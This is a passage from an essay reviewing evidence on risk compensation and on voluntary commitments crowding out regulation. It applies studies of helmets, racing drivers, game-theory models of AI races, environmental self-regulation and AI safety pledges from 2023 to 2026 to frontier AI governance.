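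The evidence for compensation is even weaker for bicycle helmets. In *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (2019), Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists who wear helmets take more risks. Eighteen found no evidence that they do, three had mixed results, and the two that supported compensation came from the same laboratory. In many of the studies, helmet wearers rode more safely, probably in part because cautious people are more likely to buy a helmet.

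Professional racing drivers behaved very differently. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One from 1963 to 1973, when cars and tracks were becoming safer. Drivers grew more reckless as their cars improved, and on average the safety changes left the number of driver casualties about the same. In terms of the formula, r was large enough to cancel s. Racing drivers have more to gain from risk than commuters do, since driving faster may win them the championship rather than just get them home a few minutes early.

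### Whether AI developers resemble racing drivers

In *Risky business* (2000), the American road safety researcher James Hedlund tried to explain such differences. He proposed that people are more likely to compensate if they notice the safety measure, if it affects them, if they have a reason to change their behaviour, and if nobody controls that behaviour tightly. Commuters may not notice an energy-absorbing steering column, and though they notice their seat belts, they have little reason to drive differently.

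AI developers notice their safeguards because they build and test them. They also have strong reasons to use any extra safety to move faster, because a company that releases a better model first can win customers and investors. Their control over releases varies. In most countries an AI company decides for itself whether a new model is ready, but it has less room to compensate where a law or an outside inspector limits that decision.

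Hedlund's remaining condition, that the measure affects the people concerned, is less certain to hold. A racing driver who crashes may die, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack would mostly be people outside the AI company. Safeguards do protect the company from lawsuits, scandal and disasters large enough to harm its own staff. But risk compensation requires that fear was already restraining people. A company that never worried about outsiders would not have been holding back for their sake, so a feeling of safety could not make it much bolder.

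Many frontier safety frameworks deliberately allow something similar to risk compensation by letting a company release a more capable model once it has stronger safeguards. This is sensible if the safeguards work as well as the company thinks. If they don't, the framework has allowed danger to increase without the added safety that was supposed to offset it.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

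Economists and political scientists have used game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to work out when rivals would compensate. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states competing over a powerful technology such as AI weapons. Each state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands well. A more powerful version is more likely to win the competition but also more likely to cause a disaster, which would harm both states and which both consider worse than losing.

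In one of their examples, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster, and one state starts ahead. If each deployment of the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both states deploy nothing while one is ahead, and only the weaker version if the other catches up. (In an equilibrium, neither state can do better by changing only its own plan.) If the risk is below about 17%, the only equilibrium is for both states to deploy the most powerful version immediately.

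If engineers cut the risk of each such deployment from 25% to 15% and the example's other numbers stay the same, then in the model the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 16%, because the states stop holding back. Even if engineers cut the risk to 5%, the chance of disaster would be slightly higher than it was at 25%, when both states were afraid. If engineers achieved nothing but both states believed that the risk had fallen to 15%, the states would deploy at the true risk of 25%, and the chance of disaster would be about 27%.

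*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that compensation weakens or reverses a safety improvement only when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. States that hate each other enough may deploy them anyway, in which case making the technology safer simply reduces the danger. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had refrained from fielding for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial improvement might persuade a government that such weapons were safe enough to field. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety advances until these are large enough to outweigh the danger from added deployment.

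AI companies in 2026 are a harder case because they already compete fiercely but also say they want restraint. In September, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several rival companies soon agreed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them.

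In their model, two companies choose how fast to improve their AI, from a standstill (0) to full speed (1). Safety research advances at a constant speed g, somewhere between the two. Whenever the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. In the simplest version, the hazard has the same value λ however far ahead the AI is, and the outcome depends on where λ falls:

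| Hazard | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| λ between the two limits | Either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not an all-out race |

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research moving at half of full speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. A low hazard therefore leads to racing, and a high one can deter it. The companies in this model know the true hazard. Suppose instead that it is 1.2, high enough to deter an all-out race, but a reassuring report persuades both companies that it is 0.4. They would race, expecting about a 33% chance of disaster in each unit of time, when the actual chance would be about 70%.

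Fudenberg and Koh found that faster safety research can make pacing possible, although the result above seems to suggest that safety work is dangerous because it lowers the hazard. When safety research moves at three quarters of full speed, the limits fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so a hazard of 0.4, which previously allowed only racing, now allows pacing too. Stafford and colleagues studied a change that makes a risky deployment less frightening. Faster safety research also reduces the growth a company gives up by waiting for it, and here this second effect is stronger.

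Secrecy makes restraint harder. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a company that breaks an agreement to go slowly may gain a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh found that at intermediate hazards, companies can keep to a slow pace only if this delay is short enough. With any delay, a race is also a possible equilibrium, however high the hazard. They suggest letting outside evaluators track a company's internal progress.

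Developers may also disagree about how difficult safety is. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that divide their computing power between performance and safety. A company that believes safety is easy thinks it can invest less in it and still avoid a disaster. In the model, when beliefs differ enough, subsidising the company that thinks safety is difficult usually improves overall safety more than subsidising its optimistic rival.

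### A weak rule on one company can relax another

A company may also relax about safety because the law requires another company to do the work. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied a common arrangement in which one company builds a general-purpose model and a second adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The first company brings the model to some level of safety, the second can raise it further, and they share the revenue. In the simplest version of their analysis, customers pay more for safer products, and each safety improvement costs more than the last.

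In one example, the two companies have equal costs and split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the general developer raises safety from 0 to 0.25 and the second company raises it to 0.5. A regulator then requires the second company alone to ensure that the finished product reaches 0.49. The general developer realises that the second company must meet this requirement even without its help, and can still make a small profit doing so. The general developer therefore invests nothing in safety. The second company pays for all the safety work and stops at exactly 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 reached without regulation.

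In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers the final safety, by about a quarter in the worst case. A floor below 0.375 has no effect. Laufer and colleagues proved that for every division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak rule of this kind backfires. Their proof covers a simple version of the market, but they saw the same effect in simulations where companies also invest in performance.

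The remedy is a stronger rule that covers both companies. If the regulator requires the general developer to reach 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1, safety doubles. Each company's profit also rises, from 0.1875 to 0.25, because each can now count on the other to do its part. Without the law, either could promise to invest more and then save money by breaking the promise. This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

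The general developer in this example correctly predicts that somebody else will meet the standard, and it cuts its effort because that is profitable. Legislators, however, are mistaken if they conclude that products have become safer because a safety law exists. Regulators can avoid this mistake by checking the whole chain of development, including companies the new duty does not cover.

### The climber who will fall

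Philosophers have taken the worry about safety measures further. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, but it won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a minor injury into a fatal one. They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

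1. AI will at some point suffer a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

Harm grows because the safeguard keeps the activity going for longer. The climber does not become careless, so this is not risk compensation in the usual sense. Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that if people believe AI is safe, it may attract more investment, which would bring dangerous systems sooner. They give no data on investors.

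Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that each step toward near-perfect safety is harder than the last, while destruction needs no precision. They argue that using AI to improve safety won't solve this, because even if AI's abilities to protect and to harm grow equally, its ability to harm will occasionally get ahead.

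These replies show that safety will never be perfect, but not that failure is certain. If the chance of failure stays at 1% a year, a failure will happen sooner or later. If the chance halves every year, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%, the total chance of failure never exceeds 2%. So the disagreement is about whether the yearly risk can keep falling or must level off above zero.

The argument does not depend on complete certainty, though. Suppose an early failure is certain without safeguards, and a later one would be ten times as bad. A safeguard that delays the failure is then worth having only if it reduces the chance of the later failure below 10%. Cutting the chance to 50% would still leave the expected harm five times as high as with no safeguard.

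People who object to the second premise hope to limit the damage when a failure comes, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could contain a very powerful system, and they note that many harms, such as deaths, are irreversible. They concede that some measures can both help prevent a fall and soften one. Handles, for example, may let a climber go higher and still land more gently, so the second premise may be false for such measures.

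The third premise is easier to challenge because it is based only on the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first successful attack will then be on the town. They answer this objection by saying that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, and that an early disaster might make a later one less likely. They admit that the balance in such cases is complicated.

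An early AI failure would save lives only if it slowed or stopped the development of more powerful systems. People might learn from it how to build better safeguards, but by the argument's logic, those safeguards would also lead people to take more risk. They might also learn very little, as Dillon and Tinsley's work on near misses suggests.

The third premise also fails for measures that limit how powerful AI becomes. A rule against climbing above ten feet, unlike chalk, doesn't help the climber go up. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view. So even if their argument succeeds, it counts against safeguards that let developers keep making their systems more powerful, and in favour of binding limits on that power.

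### People who knew the danger and raced anyway

All these arguments give beliefs about safety a large role, but competition might produce the same behaviour in people who know exactly how much danger they are in. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, which the two split if they tied.

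A player who won or tied a race could still lose all their points from it if they had made unsafe choices. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players could see this risk on their screens throughout, so they didn't have to guess how safe they were.

When the maximum risk was 90%, both players had a strong reason to cooperate. In a race of average length, two players who always chose safely would earn 59 points each, while two who always chose unsafely would expect about 7. Participants still chose unsafely 56.4% of the time, compared with 55.8% when the maximum risk was 60%. The researchers had predicted a difference between these two groups but found none. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, also did not predict how they played.

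A rival's behaviour mattered more. The odds that a player would choose unsafely were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, though less consistently. Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns in exploratory analyses after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating either as proof of cause and effect.

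The experiment also provides a rough measure of compensation. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of only 10%, and its participants chose unsafely 64% of the time. Compared with the 60% group, each unsafe choice was 83% less hazardous, but people made about 15% more of them. By the formula, the remaining harm is 0.167 × 1.147, or about 19% of the original, compared with 17% if nobody had changed their behaviour. Compensation therefore removed only about 3% of the expected gain. The comparison is imperfect, because far more of the 10% group came from South Africa, but it suggests that people in a race may compensate much less than Formula One drivers did.

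Online participants playing for a bonus of a few pounds are a poor substitute for the directors of an AI company, who must also consider laws, reputations and many rivals. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would harm other people. Still, the experiment weakens the common inference that a company that shortens its safety tests must have believed optimistic claims about AI. The company may have understood the danger and feared that a competitor would release first. In that case, more accurate warnings would do little to change its decision, but it might slow down if it could verify that its competitor was doing the same.

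## Voluntary measures and public demand for law

When a company keeps a promise to test its products more carefully, the products become safer. The promise could still leave the public worse off if legislators respond by dropping a law that would have achieved more. Crowding out happens when a weaker measure lowers support for a stronger one in this way. Voters, campaigners and officials push less hard for a law because they think somebody is already dealing with the problem.

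Most of the research comes from environmental policy, where companies have made public promises for decades. The experimental results conflict, mainly on how much public support for law falls and among whom.

### Volunteering just enough to prevent a law

Companies sometimes admit that they adopt voluntary measures to avoid regulation. The technical director of an American association of appliance makers once wrote that the only way to escape it was "to move faster than the government". Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) quote that remark in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* and work out when this strategy, which they call pre-emption, succeeds.

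In their model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens see what the companies have done and decide whether to organise, which means learning about the problem, finding allies and agreeing on a demand. If they organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. Organising and lobbying take time and money, so citizens will accept a voluntary effort that is worth less to them than a law.

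Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law is worth 100 to citizens and costs them 60 to obtain. They would gain 40 by fighting for it. If companies volunteer an effort worth 40, a law would add only another 60, which is exactly what it would cost, so citizens have no reason to fight. The companies' minimum offer depends on how hard it is to get a law:

| Cost to citizens of obtaining the law | Smallest voluntary effort that stops them |
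|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 |
| 60 | 40 |
| 100 or more | 0 |

Companies may find it too expensive to pre-empt the law with voluntary measures, and prefer to fight it, when citizens can organise at very little cost. If organising costs 100 or more, citizens will not organise even without voluntary measures, so companies need not adopt any.

Citizens lose nothing from pre-emption in this example, because they end up with 40 either way. In the full model they are better off with pre-emption, provided neither side's lobbying has much effect on how well the other's works. A rule passed on top of a voluntary effort would leave total pollution lower than a rule alone, so companies have to offer more to keep citizens from organising. But this compares voluntary effort only with the law that citizens would actually have won. Maxwell and colleagues show that this law would itself be too weak,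 partly because each citizen is tempted to leave the lobbying to others, and that voluntary effort can fall even further short of the ideal.

The good result also requires companies to do what they offered to do. Maxwell and colleagues assume that the voluntary effort is binding. Their examples are a factory that installs cleaner equipment and a logging company that sells an environmental group the right to dictate how it cuts trees, but a press release does not bind a company in this way.

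If the companies promise 40 and deliver 10, citizens who believed them get 10 instead of 40, a loss of 30. If they had expected only 10, they would have organised for a law, because it would have added 90 at a cost of 60. So a voluntary promise causes complacency only if the companies deliver less than they promised and citizens do not notice.

Citizens may notice later. In the example, they could still fight for the law and finish with 10 + 90 − 60 = 40, having lost only what they suffered while they waited. But waiting can do more damage if the harm is irreversible, or if the law has become harder to get because campaigners have moved on and the industry has grown richer. If obtaining the law now takes 95, more than the 90 it would add, it is no longer worth fighting for, and citizens are left with 10.

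Reassurance from experts can cause the same loss even if companies keep their promises. Suppose experts convince citizens that the danger is smaller than it is, and citizens then value the law at 70 instead of 100. Companies need to volunteer only 10 to stop them from pushing for the law, and can deliver the full amount. In this model, voluntary measures depend on public demand for law, so complacent citizens get less of both. People usually worry about the reverse effect, that voluntary measures will weaken the demand.

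### Toxic chemicals and Responsible Care

Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of law makes companies do more voluntarily, using American data on 17 toxic chemicals. Total releases of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required this. Releases per dollar of industrial output were lower in states where more people belonged to two large conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Clean states may attract people who join such groups, so the researchers used a statistical method that allows for influence in both directions, and the relationship remained.

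Further evidence comes from a voluntary programme that the Environmental Protection Agency started in February 1991. It asked companies to cut their releases of the 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Companies that refused or failed faced no penalty. Between 1991 and 1994 these releases fell by 42%, while releases of the other chemicals that companies had to report fell by 22%. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that companies saw the programme as a sign that regulation might follow. Alternatively, the agency may have picked chemicals whose releases were easier to cut.

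These figures support the first half of the pre-emption theory, that a threat of law produces voluntary effort, but they do not show that the effort prevented a law. A 1986 law also required the companies' factories to report their toxic releases, and the agency published the data, so anyone could compare what a company promised with what it did. Maxwell and colleagues argue that publication made it easier for citizens to organise and so raised the threat, but nobody collected comparable data before 1987 that could confirm this.

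The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began with less outside checking. Canadian producers started it in 1985, shortly after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry association adopted it in 1988. Members pledged to follow codes on pollution, accidents and the safety of neighbours, but for years the association neither required independent audits nor expelled members that did little to follow them.

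In 2000 the management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the toxic release data to compare members with other chemical companies. Members had not improved faster, and seemed to have improved more slowly. In the example, the damage comes from this kind of gap between promise and delivery. King and Lenox could hardly have found the gap without the reporting law. The American association later required members to obtain outside certification.

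Responsible Care may also have displaced stronger measures. Maxwell and colleagues cite a 1990 report that Union Carbide had used its membership as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. But the programme, which the American industry had adopted in 1988, did not prevent Congress from greatly expanding the regulation of toxic air pollution in 1990. It is hard to know whether Congress would have passed a tougher law without the programme, so researchers turned to experiments.

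### How people react when companies volunteer

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports the experiments that found the largest effect. The participants were members of the public, government officials, and activists affiliated with Audubon, an American bird conservation group. Across six environmental issues, they rated their support for a government regulation on a 100-point scale before and after reading about voluntary action by companies. The descriptions varied in how much the companies were doing and how many had joined.

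When every company in the industry had joined, support fell in all three groups:

| Group | Fall in support when all companies joined |
|---|---|
| Public | 10 to 11 points, from 50 |
| Audubon affiliates | 20 points after deep action, 14 after shallow action, from 69 |
| Officials | 11 or 9 points |

When only half the companies had joined, the effects ranged from near zero to 3 points. People who answer the same question twice may change their answer because they think the researchers expect it. That cannot explain much here, since participants who read that half the companies had joined also answered twice and hardly changed their answers.

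The public's reaction barely depended on how much each company did. An industry that wants to avoid regulation would therefore do better to have every company sign a modest promise than to have half of them sign an ambitious one. Activists did respond differently to deep and shallow action, but even shallow action reduced their support for the regulation by a fifth. After deep action, they supported it about as much as the public had at the start.

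Dana and Nadler reported in 2019 that corporate action can raise support for a law. Someone who hears that companies have already changed their practices may conclude that a law is affordable and that the industry will not fight it.

Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) report both reactions in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (ESG stands for "environmental, social and governance" and refers to companies' efforts in those areas.) They ran two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans, using real corporate promises. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste before giving their opinion of a law that would add a refundable deposit to the price of bottles. Reading the pledges did not significantly change their opinion of the law. It improved their opinion of Coca-Cola, but did not make the company better at persuading them for or against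 the law.

Kim and colleagues designed their second experiment so that opinions should shift easily. It concerned neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views about them and they had produced the greatest crowding out in earlier work by Malhotra and colleagues. Participants read about Walmart's efforts, with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Their support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 higher than that of people who had not read about the efforts. They were more likely to think that the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support for regulation, but this was largely offset by their belief that Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with more support.

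Coca-Cola and Walmart are single companies, so these results fit the finding that partial participation has little effect. Kim and colleagues' repeat of the test in which a whole industry joins is the more serious challenge. It found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, compared with the 10 or 11 that Malhotra and colleagues had reported for the public.

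The true effect on the general public is therefore probably small. But Kim and colleagues did not retest activists or officials, and they say their results do not settle whether voluntary efforts help companies lobby regulators or lead campaigners to target companies instead of laws. In the pre-emption model, the outcome depends on whether people organise, and a committed minority does most of the organising. A 20-point fall in support among campaigners could stop a bill even if the average voter's views did not change.

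Some evidence from Switzerland also suggests that voluntary measures weaken support for regulation among the people who care most about the problem. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, surveyed 2,112 voting-age adults about either plastic packaging or carbon emissions from cars. Some read a neutral text, others read about the industry's voluntary efforts, and others read about those efforts and then an article accusing the companies of greenwashing, which means making a business look greener than it is. Participants on the left, and those most concerned about the environment, supported regulation less after reading about the voluntary efforts. Support rose slightly among those on the right or less concerned, but the increase was not statistically significant. Kolcava could not randomly assign people's politics or environmental concern, so something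 else about these groups may explain the difference.

The experiment also bears on the part of the worked example where citizens who discover a broken promise can go back to fighting for a law. Compared with the neutral text, Kolcava's accusation lowered participants' belief that the voluntary measures worked by 0.68 points on a 7-point scale. But it hardly changed their support for binding limits or for making companies report on their progress. Exposing a broken promise may therefore not be enough to restart a campaign. However, many participants already favoured rules on disposable products, which left little room for support to rise, and one magazine article is much weaker than a scandal.

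### The feeling of having done enough

People may also become complacent because of their own efforts. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity, and the political scientist Seth Werfel used it to survey about 12,000 people. Half received a checklist of energy-saving actions and ticked those they had taken. Those who received the checklist were about 13% less likely than the other half to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, according to Kubota (2017), in *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*. Werfel later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it before, and those who ticked the most boxes turned most strongly against government action.

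Werfel argues that people thought they had made enough progress. A checklist with a single very easy action had no effect, which supports this explanation. But ticking a box to agree that recycling was important lowered support for the tax by 15%, and the effect was largest among people who said they cared most about the environment. Werfel warned against applying the result to lifelong environmentalists who campaign for government action.

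In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported six related experiments on nudges, which steer people's choices without limiting them. The nudge they tested would enrol electricity customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Offering it reduced support for a carbon tax, including in one experiment with people involved in policymaking. The researchers thought the nudge gave people false hope of solving climate change painlessly. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, support for the tax no longer fell, and people still liked the nudge.

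Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support for climate*, similarly recommends presenting such behaviour as a step toward the larger goal of limiting climate change. A government that wants both a nudge and a tax can easily follow this advice, but a company that adopts voluntary measures to prevent a law has no reason to.

Later work suggests that this kind of crowding out depends on who pays for the policy. In Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, an experiment with 1,846 New Zealanders with small rural properties, reading about the importance of individual action lowered support for climate policy in farming but was less likely to affect support for protecting wildlife. *Moderating spillover* found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely harms support for climate policy, and does so only under certain conditions, one of which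 is that the cost appears to fall on individuals rather than industry. People who have already made sacrifices may feel that a tax would burden them a second time.

The best test of real political behaviour found no crowding out. *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law. The researchers offered some participants the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund, then measured how they intended to vote and how much they donated to political causes. Donations are more convincing than survey ratings because they cost money. The offer did not lower support for the law and may have raised it slightly. A repeat in Britain gave similar results.

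A law on frontier AI would mostly impose duties on a few large companies, so ordinary people would have little reason to feel that they had already done their share. The Japanese and New Zealand results are therefore a poor guide to AI, and the experiments on industry promises are a closer comparison.

### Soft rules that harden into law

Other scholars expect weak measures to help bring about strong ones. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal made this argument about international agreements in 2000. They define hard law as precise, binding obligations that an outside body interprets and enforces. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects. Hard law takes a long time to negotiate, and governments hesitate to bind themselves when they do not know how a rule will turn out. Softer agreements are easier to reach, and they let governments learn about the problem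 and each other so that they can tighten the rules later.

Supporters of this view often cite the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research and exchange information, but set no limits on any chemical. It also set up regular meetings and a procedure for adding stricter agreements. Two and a half years later, the Montreal Protocol required countries to cut their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by half, and later amendments turned the cuts into a ban.

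The convention probably made the protocol quicker to negotiate, but it was not the only cause. Two months after the signing, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which made the danger much harder to dismiss. Governments later used the same design for climate change, but ended up with a weaker agreement than the ozone protocol. They adopted a framework convention in 1992 and a protocol in 1997 that set binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified the protocol. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it.

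The Vienna Convention required no cuts in CFCs, so it also gave people little reason to think the problem was solved. A voluntary promise to reduce a harm is more likely to reassure people than a promise to study it.

There is also a formal argument that voluntary commitments can work better than a general rule. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model two developers racing for a large prize. As in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, an unsafe developer moves faster but may lose everything in a disaster. Call the unsafe developer's speed s, compared with 1 for a safe developer, and the chance of disaster p. When the prize is large enough to outweigh other earnings, there are three ranges:

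| Chance of disaster | With s = 1.5 | Result without any rule |
|---|---|---|
| p below 1 − 1/s | Below 33% | Developers race unsafely, and as a pair they gain from it |
| p between the limits | 33% to 78% | Developers race unsafely, but both would gain from caution |
| p above 1 − 1/(3s) | Above 78% | Developers are cautious without a rule |

The lower limit comes from comparing two safe developers with two unsafe ones. The unsafe pair earns the prize s times as fast but keeps it only with probability 1 − p, so the safe pair does better once s(1 − p) falls below 1. The upper limit is higher because an unsafe developer who faces a safe one wins the whole prize, so developers are tempted to act unsafely even when both would do better by being safe.

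A rule that punishes all unsafe development can make developers cautious in the middle range of risk, but it also slows down projects in the lowest range, where developers gain from speed. Han and colleagues instead let developers choose whether to promise each other to be safe. Developers who sign and then cheat are slowed down as punishment. Those who refuse to sign aren't punished, but they get no advantage over the signers, because signers are cautious only with each other. In the middle range most developers sign and keep their word, while in the lowest range most stay out and race. The promises therefore produce caution where it is worthwhile, without a regulator having to know how large the risk is.

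This is a good argument for letting companies decide whether to join, but it does not support promises without penalties. In the model, the other developer or an institution sanctions developers that break their commitments. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers sign and then cheat. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to enforce such commitments. Their model counts only the developers' own gains and losses. If a disaster harmed other people, caution would be worth more than the model implies, and some races in the lowest range would no longer be beneficial.

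### When a weak measure displaces a strong one

The order of events does not show whether a voluntary measure helped or hindered a law. A law that follows a voluntary measure might have come sooner without it, and when no law follows, the measure may not be the reason. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, points out that governments may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has already made an environmental tax impossible. In that case the agreement exists because the tax failed, and removing it would leave the public with neither.

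Voluntary measures are most likely to displace a stronger law when the whole industry joins, when people think the problem is nearly solved, and when they cannot easily see how little the measures achieve. Displacement also requires that the stronger law had a chance of passing.

A weak measure is more likely to lead to law when it produces information that outsiders can use, as the Vienna Convention's research and the American reporting duty did. It helps if governments have already agreed when to meet again, because then nobody has to campaign to reopen the subject. The threat of law must also remain credible. In the pre-emption model, companies volunteer because they fear stricter regulation, so a government that promises never to regulate removes their reason to volunteer.

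Universal participation also favours law, because a law requiring what every company already does costs the industry little. Companies that keep their promises may even welcome a rule that stops rivals from cheating, but they are less likely to welcome a law that goes beyond the promise. A voluntary standard may thus become law more easily while making anything stricter harder to pass. People who ask whether voluntary measures lead to regulation should also ask whether the regulation is stronger than the promise.

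### The missing experiment on AI

No published survey experiment appears to have tested whether AI companies' safety promises lower public demand for AI law. Some AI laws have followed such promises, but for the reasons above, that sequence is weak evidence for or against such an effect.

In the closest experiment, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 American adults either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic, lowered their support for regulation, and raised their support for subsidies to adopt AI-enabled technology. So good news about AI can weaken demand for rules. But the messages described the technology's benefits, not anyone's promise to control it, and attitudes to energy use may be easier to change than attitudes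 to catastrophic risk.

Surveys also show what people want before anyone reassures them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between sets of AI rules. On average, they preferred government authority to private authority, and safety to innovation. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies, while Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, but trust in technology companies was not significantly related to support. If these relationships are causal, which a survey cannot establish, a company's promise could reduce demand for law by convincing people that the danger has passed, but would do little if it only improved the company's image.

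Researchers could test this with the method of Malhotra and colleagues. They could tell some participants that every leading developer had signed a safety accord and others that only half had, then ask both groups about a specific bill. A third group could read the same accord with a statement that no authority enforces it, since Hagmann and colleagues found that being candid about a weak measure helped protect support for a strong one. Government officials and activists would be the most useful participants, because their support fell in the earlier experiments and Kim and colleagues did not retest either group.

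## AI pledges and summit declarations from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, AI companies and governments have made enough voluntary promises to test the crowding-out theory against events. If promises weaken the demand for law, public support for regulation should fall after companies make them, and legislators should cite them as a reason to wait. If promises instead help bring about law, some of them should reappear in statutes. These events are weaker evidence than an experiment because much else happened in the same years, but they involve real legislators and bills.

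### What companies and governments promised

| Agreement | Who signed | Main promise |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Test models before release, protect their files, label AI content |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union | Cooperate to understand the serious risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a frontier safety framework, and stop if safeguards cannot keep risk within its limits |
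| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Make AI inclusive, sustainable and safe |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Cooperate on seven themes, one of them security and trust |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | Set up internal controls and outside audits |

The companies that signed voluntary commitments in 2023 expected a law to follow and said they would keep their promises until regulations covered substantially the same issues. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials called the promises "an important bridge to government action" and said they would keep seeking legislation. But Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that the companies had accepted some outside oversight without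 settling who would audit them or hold them to account.

The Seoul commitments went furthest. Each company agreed to name the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies were to publish these limits by the next summit, in Paris. By then the American government had changed, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

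### How many promises companies kept

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani published the main study of the White House commitments in 2025. They turned the eight promises into detailed criteria and scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model. Their average score on that commitment was 17%, and 11 of them scored zero.

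A company that scored zero may have protected its weights well and said nothing about it. But the public cannot rely on a promise it cannot check. In the pre-emption model of Maxwell and colleagues, citizens lose out when companies deliver less than they promised and nobody notices, which can easily happen when companies say nothing about their security.

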